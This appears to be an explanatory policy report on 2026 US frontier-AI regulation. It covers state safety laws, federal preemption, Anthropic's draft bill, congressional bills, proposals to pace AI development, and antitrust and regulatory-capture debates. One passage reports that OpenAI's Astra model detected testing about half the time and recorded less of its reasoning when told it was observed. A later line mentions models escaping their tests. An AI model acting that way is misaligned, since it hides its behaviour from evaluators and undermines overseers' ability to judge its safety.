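| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | A report to each state within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Compulsory only in Illinois | One audit a year |
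| Disclosure statement | New York and Illinois only | Two filings |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None in the RAISE Act | One policy for all staff |

A developer that follows the strictest version of each duty complies everywhere and has to do most of the work only once. In June 2026, OpenAI described the three laws as "harmonized approaches", which is inconsistent with calling them a patchwork.

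Costs could still multiply if more states required audits and each required its own. Suppose, hypothetically, that a yearly audit costs $2 million. Fifty separate audits would cost $100 million a year, or 20% of revenue for the smallest developer that the heavier state duties cover. If every state accepted the same audit, the cost would be 0.4% of revenue. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for common standards that would let one audit count in several jurisdictions. States could agree on such standards among themselves, without Congress overriding state laws.

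OpenAI's Chris Lehane also argues that a patchwork of state laws diverts money from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. That may be true of state AI laws in general, but it is a poor argument against these three laws, which put most of their duties on the largest developers.

The first premise is stronger, at least when a state tries to stop a model. According to Mowshowitz, eight states that were suing OpenAI asked in October for a ban on further testing of its advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If a judge granted the ban, customers in the other 42 states would also have to wait for the models, even though their own governments had not requested it. That is a good reason to let the federal government decide when to halt a model, but a much weaker reason to stop California from requiring a safety framework, because a framework published for Californians does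 not harm Texans and may help them.

### The moratorium that failed

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws. Under its proposal, companies that volunteered their models for federal review would be shielded from some liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Lehane said companies should have an incentive to take part, and that state reviews would not be nearly as good as federal ones.

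Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported that more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had passed yet, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws on frontier AI that states might pass later. It offered a voluntary review in place of compulsory duties.

Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, and that White House staff complained about the company at a meeting. In The New York Times on 5 June, Amodei urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for a decade (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*).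 On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. A leaked draft of the order had said SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Governors and legislators from both parties objected. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

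The federal government could still put pressure on a state. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which dealt mainly with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In May the governor signed a narrower replacement, before any court had decided whether the original law was valid. Musk does not oppose every state AI law. In 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047.

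### From resisting state laws to citing them

Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It accepted part of the patchwork argument. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, it said it would prefer federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic also feared that without the law, competition would give labs an incentive to cut back their own safety work and disclosures. It later supported the RAISE Act and SB 315.

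OpenAI, which took longer to change its position, is the clearest example of a company that resisted state laws on frontier safety and later cited them as models. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier risks were a federal matter, and its March 2025 proposal would have shielded participating companies from laws such as SB 53. By June 2026, it was writing that the requirements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 "should serve as the foundation" for federal legislation.

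Meanwhile, the laws had become milder. According to CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after "fierce opposition". California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. But milder laws don't fully explain the change in position, because OpenAI later supported the compulsory audits in Illinois.

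### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its current strategy "reverse federalism". States would first settle on common rules for frontier models. Congress would then adopt those rules nationally, give CAISI a formal role in testing models, and override state laws on the same risks. States could still legislate on other matters, such as child protection and data centres' electricity use.

The strategy also guides OpenAI's lobbying. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, the company has been working state by state to get similar laws passed. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argued that states can create a "de facto national standard" even if Congress does nothing, as long as they pass laws "that mirror one another". This is a reasonable way to get rules sooner, and if Congress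 did act later, it would be copying a text that companies had already learned to follow.

However, OpenAI also praises the states as "laboratories of democracy", and states can't test new policies if they may only copy existing laws. Illinois legislators departed from the laws in California and New York by making outside audits compulsory, which they would not have done if they had followed the advice to mirror other states. Lehane now lists audits among the essential elements of a national standard. Massachusetts senators proposed the next departure, which OpenAI opposed.

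Lehane draws the line there because, he argues, states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Federal testers do have access to classified information that no state has. But Massachusetts would have developers hire private evaluators, so the state wouldn't do the reviews itself.

Anthropic sets stricter conditions for preemption. It wrote in June that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, Anthropic wants Congress to override only state rules on the specific functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's proposal, courts would settle ambiguous cases in favour of the states, and a company that followed the federal rules could still lose a lawsuit under state law. OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's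 position on liability. It wanted liability protections in March 2025, but its 2026 blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors".

If Congress copied the three state laws and funded CAISI to test models, OpenAI would have most of what it asked for, and states could no longer demand more. But Anthropic would still want independent risk evaluations before it accepted preemption. It might also insist on a power to block releases, though this is less clear because its framework only suggests ways to create one. If those suggestions aren't requirements, Anthropic's conditions for preemption are weaker than they sound.

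### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft federal law. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says the draft would have overridden state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and reports of critical incidents. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

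In place of the state rules, developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would have assessed each lab periodically. If they found an imminent risk, they would have had 72 hours to tell the department, which could then have asked a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge could have done so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

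Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the draft law would leave people less protected than they already were. He read one clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a dangerous model. Only the federal government could then suspend one, and he thought the draft made that too hard to do. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not override any of those laws. Mowshowitz collected these criticisms in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

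Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other frontier labs had done less. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought its emergency powers and rulemaking were weaker. He also criticised it for not requiring the government to license auditors. He said one argument for the weaker powers was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse strong ones. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after the government's export controls forced it to withdraw two models in June.

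Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language but left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure labs can shut models down. He pointed out that the draft let a court halt a model's internal use and preserved state law on whistleblowers, children's safety and liability. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation elsewhere.

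Cimino defended the high threshold for blocking a model by saying that it came from California law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but there they define which risks a developer must assess and report. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when a judge could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of anyone planning to use it that way. The developer would have to address that risk under SB 53, but under the draft its lawyers could argue that the danger was not imminent, and might well win.

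Bores was therefore right that the draft fell short of Anthropic's own condition. The June framework had suggested that an agency could act on a finding of "significant" risk, even if the risk was not imminent. Overriding state audit rules would apparently also have blocked the Massachusetts evaluations, which Anthropic had publicly supported. Cimino's changes might fix this, but he promised them only after the draft leaked.

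### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
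| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

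The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion on preemption has changed. It grew out of a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026. Saxena reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. The narrower version they introduced in July would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

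OpenAI has supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. In July, before the bill's formal introduction, Lehane called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward" and said that many of its provisions deserved support. In September, OpenAI endorsed the audit clause, while Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which addressed many of the same issues but had weaker emergency powers. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the July version from Trahan's office, quoted think tanks and advocacy groups but no AI developer. Trahan's office chose whom to quote, so the omission doesn't show that developers opposed the bill.

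The companies' June plans give some idea of how they might judge the two newer bills. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, which OpenAI ruled out in its plan. This requirement also goes further than Anthropic's plan, under which a developer could release a model unless an agency or a court objected. The SAFE AI Act's safety standards would give officials more discretion than Anthropic's plan, under which they would act on specific violations.

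### When preemption amounts to deregulation

If Congress overrides a state duty and puts nothing in its place, the duty disappears. The 2025 moratorium would have done this for ten years. A weak federal rule has a similar effect if it stops states from adding to it. For example, a federal law that required developers to publish a framework but not to hire an auditor would cancel Illinois's audit requirement, even if Congress called the law a national safety standard.

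If Congress overrode the state laws on, say, 1 March 2027 but its own rules started 18 months later, developers would have no duty under either set of laws until September 2028. The Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 would never happen. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act but asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

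Some people who accept a federal role in regulating AI share this worry. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called Obernolte and Trahan's June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposes broad preemption because Congress might not keep up. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed three-year override.

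Supporters of preemption reply that they want consistency, not an absence of rules. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at the December panel. They can also point out that the bills leave much of state law in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act preserved generally applicable laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors. "Deregulation" is therefore too strong a word for some proposals. But general laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, while the state requirements that would be preempted are meant to prevent harm.

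If the same frontier model is sold in every state, as the patchwork argument assumes, an audit that Illinois requires also helps to protect people in Ohio. A supporter of a national standard might argue that a modest rule for fifty states protects more people than a strict rule for three, but for frontier models this is mostly wrong.

The political argument is better. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and some members want limits on state regulation in return for their votes. Trahan may have lost her Republican co-author by giving up the stronger form of preemption. Democrats will have to concede less after the November elections, since from January they will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. But they will still need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and the president can veto what Congress passes.

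Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, would also accept national rules if they set a minimum and not a maximum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A national minimum answers the charge of deregulation but only partly answers the companies' complaint, because states could still add different requirements above it.

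Somebody would also have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose federal law required developers to report four kinds of incident within 24 hours, and a state required them to report those four and six others within 72 hours. The federal law would have the shorter deadline, but the state law would cover more incidents. A court could keep the state's longer list and apply the federal deadline to the four kinds on both lists, or it could strike down the whole state law. Developers wouldn't know which until somebody sued and a court ruled.

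## Should the law limit the pace of development?

No law in force limits how fast a company may make its AI models more capable. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills in Congress, would let CAISI set such limits, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading labs agreed publicly that development should slow down. People who want this ask for different things:

- A pause would stop companies from training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until they met some condition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for one of six months.
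- A speed limit would let training continue but restrict how quickly one model could lead to the next.
- Pacing is the broader aim of slowing gains in capability enough for safety work to keep up. A speed limit is one way to do it.

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he compared pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

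Pauses, speed limits and other pacing rules all regulate development itself. Suppose a company finishes a model and never releases it, but uses thousands of copies of it to develop a successor. A rule about releases would not apply. A pause would forbid the company to train the successor, a speed limit would make it wait before putting the copies to work, and other pacing rules might delay the work until the company had better safeguards.

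### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei argued in September, and again on 30 November, that companies should keep building AI, but more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits.

He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, found that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean research goes eight times as fast, since people write more code when it takes less effort. METR's estimate is more useful. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help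 from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei also argues that safety work is not keeping up. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's Astra model may be a better one. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

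But AI can also speed up safety research. The economics blog Noahpinion describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. One experiment with two people is weak evidence, but it suggests that safety research could keep up better with AI development if companies devoted more of their AI labour to it.

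The last part of the argument is that no company can slow down alone, because competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their training in 2026 without waiting for anyone, but only for weeks, whereas Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the September essay, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November, then paused general releases of new frontier models until it could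 detect misuse better.

Amodei therefore wants a law. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it also covers those that won't cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that, because laws take time, he wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime. These standards might limit the computing power used for training, or require a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability to pass safety checks before companies develop it further.

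In June, Anthropic was more cautious about acting first. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. A company could hold that position and never have to stop, because the other labs might never agree.

### The five principles

The November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles, as summarised by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, are:

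1. Risk assessments. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. The government or licensed outsiders must test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders work inside each lab with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
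5. Pacing. A company may not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic's June framework focused on whether a company could release a model. The second principle would let the government stop a training run before there was a model to release. The fifth principle is the most ambitious and the hardest to write into law, because someone would have to decide how much safety each gain in capability requires.

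### How the waiting period would work

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model starts to shape its successor, so that people have time to study it. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of its own and has separately delayed its next model.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own wait | Anthropic's training delay |
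|---|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | Using a model that advances the frontier for research on more capable models | The start of the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training |
| How long | 60 to 90 days | 14 days | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Who can extend it | A qualified agency | Anthropic | Anthropic |
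| Status | A proposal to Congress | A voluntary experiment | A single voluntary delay |

Fourteen days is a very short time to study a model, given that Apollo Research's investigation at OpenAI was due to take four months. Amodei says even a limited wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer a short wait while it is the only company waiting, and a law would weaken that reason by imposing the same delay on its rivals.

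How far a wait sets a lab back depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's existing model lets it do 1.8 days of research per day, compared with researchers who have no AI, and that its new model would let it do 2. After a 75-day wait, the lab has done 135 days' worth of research instead of 150, and it can make up the difference in about a week. If the new model would let it do 5 days of research per day, the same wait sets the lab back by 48 days. The rule would therefore delay labs only a little while AI speeds up research modestly, and much more if the speed-up became extreme. This is roughly how a control rod should work, but it also means the waiting period would not by itself provide anything like the year or two that Amodei wants.

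The rule would also be easy to get around if Congress drafted it loosely. A lab could divide one large improvement into five small ones, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable. Anthropic sensibly exempts safety and security research from its own wait, but a lot of research is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

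For now, the public has to take Anthropic's word for both the wait and the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for training. However, the delay is probably real, because Anthropic told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic says the delay was not a response to any incident. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

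### Who agreed and who objected

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the September essay on the day it appeared. Altman then wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, but that pacing did not mean stopping. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he thought the labs' older safety frameworks had focused too much on finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

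Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also welcomed pacing, provided that a handful of organisations could not control it. These endorsements required little sacrifice, because nobody had yet proposed a numerical limit that any of the signatories would have to obey.

OpenAI thinks the pace of AI development should be decided partly by democratic means. Its June blueprint, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, says that as recursive self-improvement emerges, "societies will need ways to shape the trajectory of AI development". At that point, OpenAI mainly wanted CAISI to keep policymakers informed. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further, calling for labs to act jointly and for governments to change the labs' incentives. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain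 in control of the future* endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

OpenAI's most specific proposal would have companies act first. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, which may be why Pachocki would use other measurements too. He did not propose a level for the limits or a starting date.

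Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their models safe, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He also said that Meta had held back its own Muse model for months. This supports his claim that a company can choose to wait, but it is in some tension with his August warning that a one-month delay "could add significant risk to American leadership", though that warning was about policies that slow all American releases.

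Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, also disagreed. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to the power the November plan would give a regulator. He said Amodei spends pages on making AI safe but none on making sure officials behave well. The June export controls on Anthropic's models show that this worry is reasonable, and the case for it is stronger if officials can stop research as well as sales. Smaller firms also argue that a slowdown would protect the leading companies.

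According to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*, President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the first essay because "whoever wins AI, wins". He did accept the need for some guardrails. Other politicians think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

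### Would China overtake?

Trump's and Zuckerberg's objection is the most influential argument against slowing down. It has four premises:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but only narrowly.
2. A rule that delays American models costs about as much of the lead as the delay itself.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. Americans, and perhaps everyone else, are safer if the United States stays ahead.

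The first premise is broadly right, though nobody knows the exact size of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Epoch compares release dates, and American labs often keep their best models internal for months. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights only about three months behind the best public closed ones in December 2026. A month would be between a ninth and a third of the lead, depending on whether the lead is closer to nine months or three.

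The second premise doesn't hold for every rule. In the example above, a 75-day wait delayed a lab by only about a week. Limits on computing power would also slow labs less than they seem to, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling adds a little over three months, and halving the American labs' computing power would set them back about three months. They would still be ahead if their lead is nine months, but would have no lead left if it is three months, Raschka's figure.

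The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the premise on other grounds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that removing safety rules doesn't reliably speed up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. This may well be true of testing standards or liability rules, but it doesn't help Amodei much, because a limit on the pace of development works only if it slows development.

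The third premise does not account for how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. They can train on the answers of American models (a method called distillation) and copy techniques that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of about seven. If American labs released their models six months later, Chinese labs would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might barely change.

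There is little evidence for that estimate, and it depends on the unreleased models staying secret. Anyone who stole a model's weights during a waiting period would get everything the delay was supposed to withhold. Distillation may also become less important. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections work, slowing American labs would do less to slow Chinese ones, but the American lead should grow anyway.

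China might also agree to slow down. Amodei's September essay proposed four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Inspectors would need access to the computers, which neither the United States nor China is likely to grant soon.

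The same article describes a mathematical model of a race between two countries, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. When the leader pauses, the laggard may be tempted to sprint to catch up. In the model, the laggard loses this temptation if it becomes more worried about losing control of AI, but not if it has fewer chips. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and also to cooperate with it on safety, but the restrictions may make cooperation harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". There is still some hope for cooperation, since the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

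As for the fourth premise, a lead does protect against some dangers. If American companies and officials get a powerful hacking model first, they can use it to repair their own systems before an enemy has one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Abiri replies that a race without safety rules makes both countries less safe, for instance by spreading tools for making biological weapons and making it more likely that somebody deploys a system nobody can control.

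Abiri's reply is strongest for loss of control. If an American model took over much of the internet, it wouldn't help Americans that the model was built in California. His reply is weaker for espionage and war, where it matters who has the better model. Abiri adds that leads don't last, since the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A short lead is a poor reason to give up safety permanently, but it also gives Amodei reason to worry about how long the United States can go slowly without falling behind.

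AI companies cite competition with China on both sides of this debate. Zuckerberg uses it to argue against anything that delays American releases, while also supporting export controls on chips. Amodei uses it to argue for those controls, which would preserve a lead that American labs could use to work on safety. Altman agreed in 2025 that heavy-handed prior approval would hurt America in the race with China, but wrote in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

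### Could rivals legally agree to slow down?

Anthropic can decide on its own to delay training its next model without breaking competition law, but if it agrees with OpenAI and Google that all three will delay, they may be forming a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a standard example is a deal between competitors to produce less.

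*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the legality of an agreement between labs to slow development depends almost entirely on how a court classifies it. Courts treat an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output as illegal in itself, and a good safety reason probably wouldn't change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A joint programme of safety research in which each lab sets its own timetable would therefore carry much less legal risk than a promise to slow down together.

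In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that an association could not decide for itself that competition was bad for the public. AI labs that made a similar defence would have to explain why their case was different.

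Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This exemption would cover the agreement itself, which carries most of the legal risk.

OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman wrote that labs don't need to wait for an exemption or a law before giving the public more confidence in their work. But Infobae, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust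 law. OpenAI probably doesn't need an exemption to discuss safety with competitors or to slow down by itself. It may need one for the limits that Pachocki proposed two months later, because competitors would be promising one another not to build better products.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was hostile to an exemption. Speaking for himself, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. The Justice Department, which also enforces the Sherman Act, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who had the job under President Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

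The officials' main precedent is a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. It would help a lab that wanted to warn its rivals about a new way for models to escape their tests, but it does not settle whether labs may agree on when to train or release a model. The government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors do not settle this either, because the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* found in July 2026 that nobody had replaced them.

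Companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan to coordinate. A law that set the limits would carry even less antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same legal limit aren't conspiring with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to an antitrust waiver because a small group of companies could use it to write the rules. A law passed by Congress would answer part of that objection, but it would take the longest, and Amodei wants the labs to start coordinating before Congress passes one.

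## Small developers, open-weight models and regulatory capture

Aidan Gomez's objection to an antitrust waiver belongs to a broader charge, that the largest AI companies ask for regulation because it protects them from competitors. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules, or the regulator, for their own benefit. The charge has four steps:

1. Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and tests, which are much the same for a small company as for a large one.
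2. Large labs can easily pay them.
3. Small rivals can't.
4. So large labs ask for rules in order to keep rivals out.

In September 2026, Gomez wrote in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that a few dominant companies were using fear to dictate terms to everyone else, and called them a cartel. Two days later Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, speaking for himself, said that AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express. A year earlier, Appenzeller and Perault (2025), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had similarly argued in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that compliance costs would leave the market more concentrated and consumers with fewer choices.

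Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His main example is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission named three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, and it never published criteria by which a fourth could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities. The example is a good warning about how governments should license safety evaluators. But the barrier protected the rating agencies from competition, not the companies that sold the bonds, so it doesn't show that compulsory testing of AI models would protect Anthropic from competition by Cohere.

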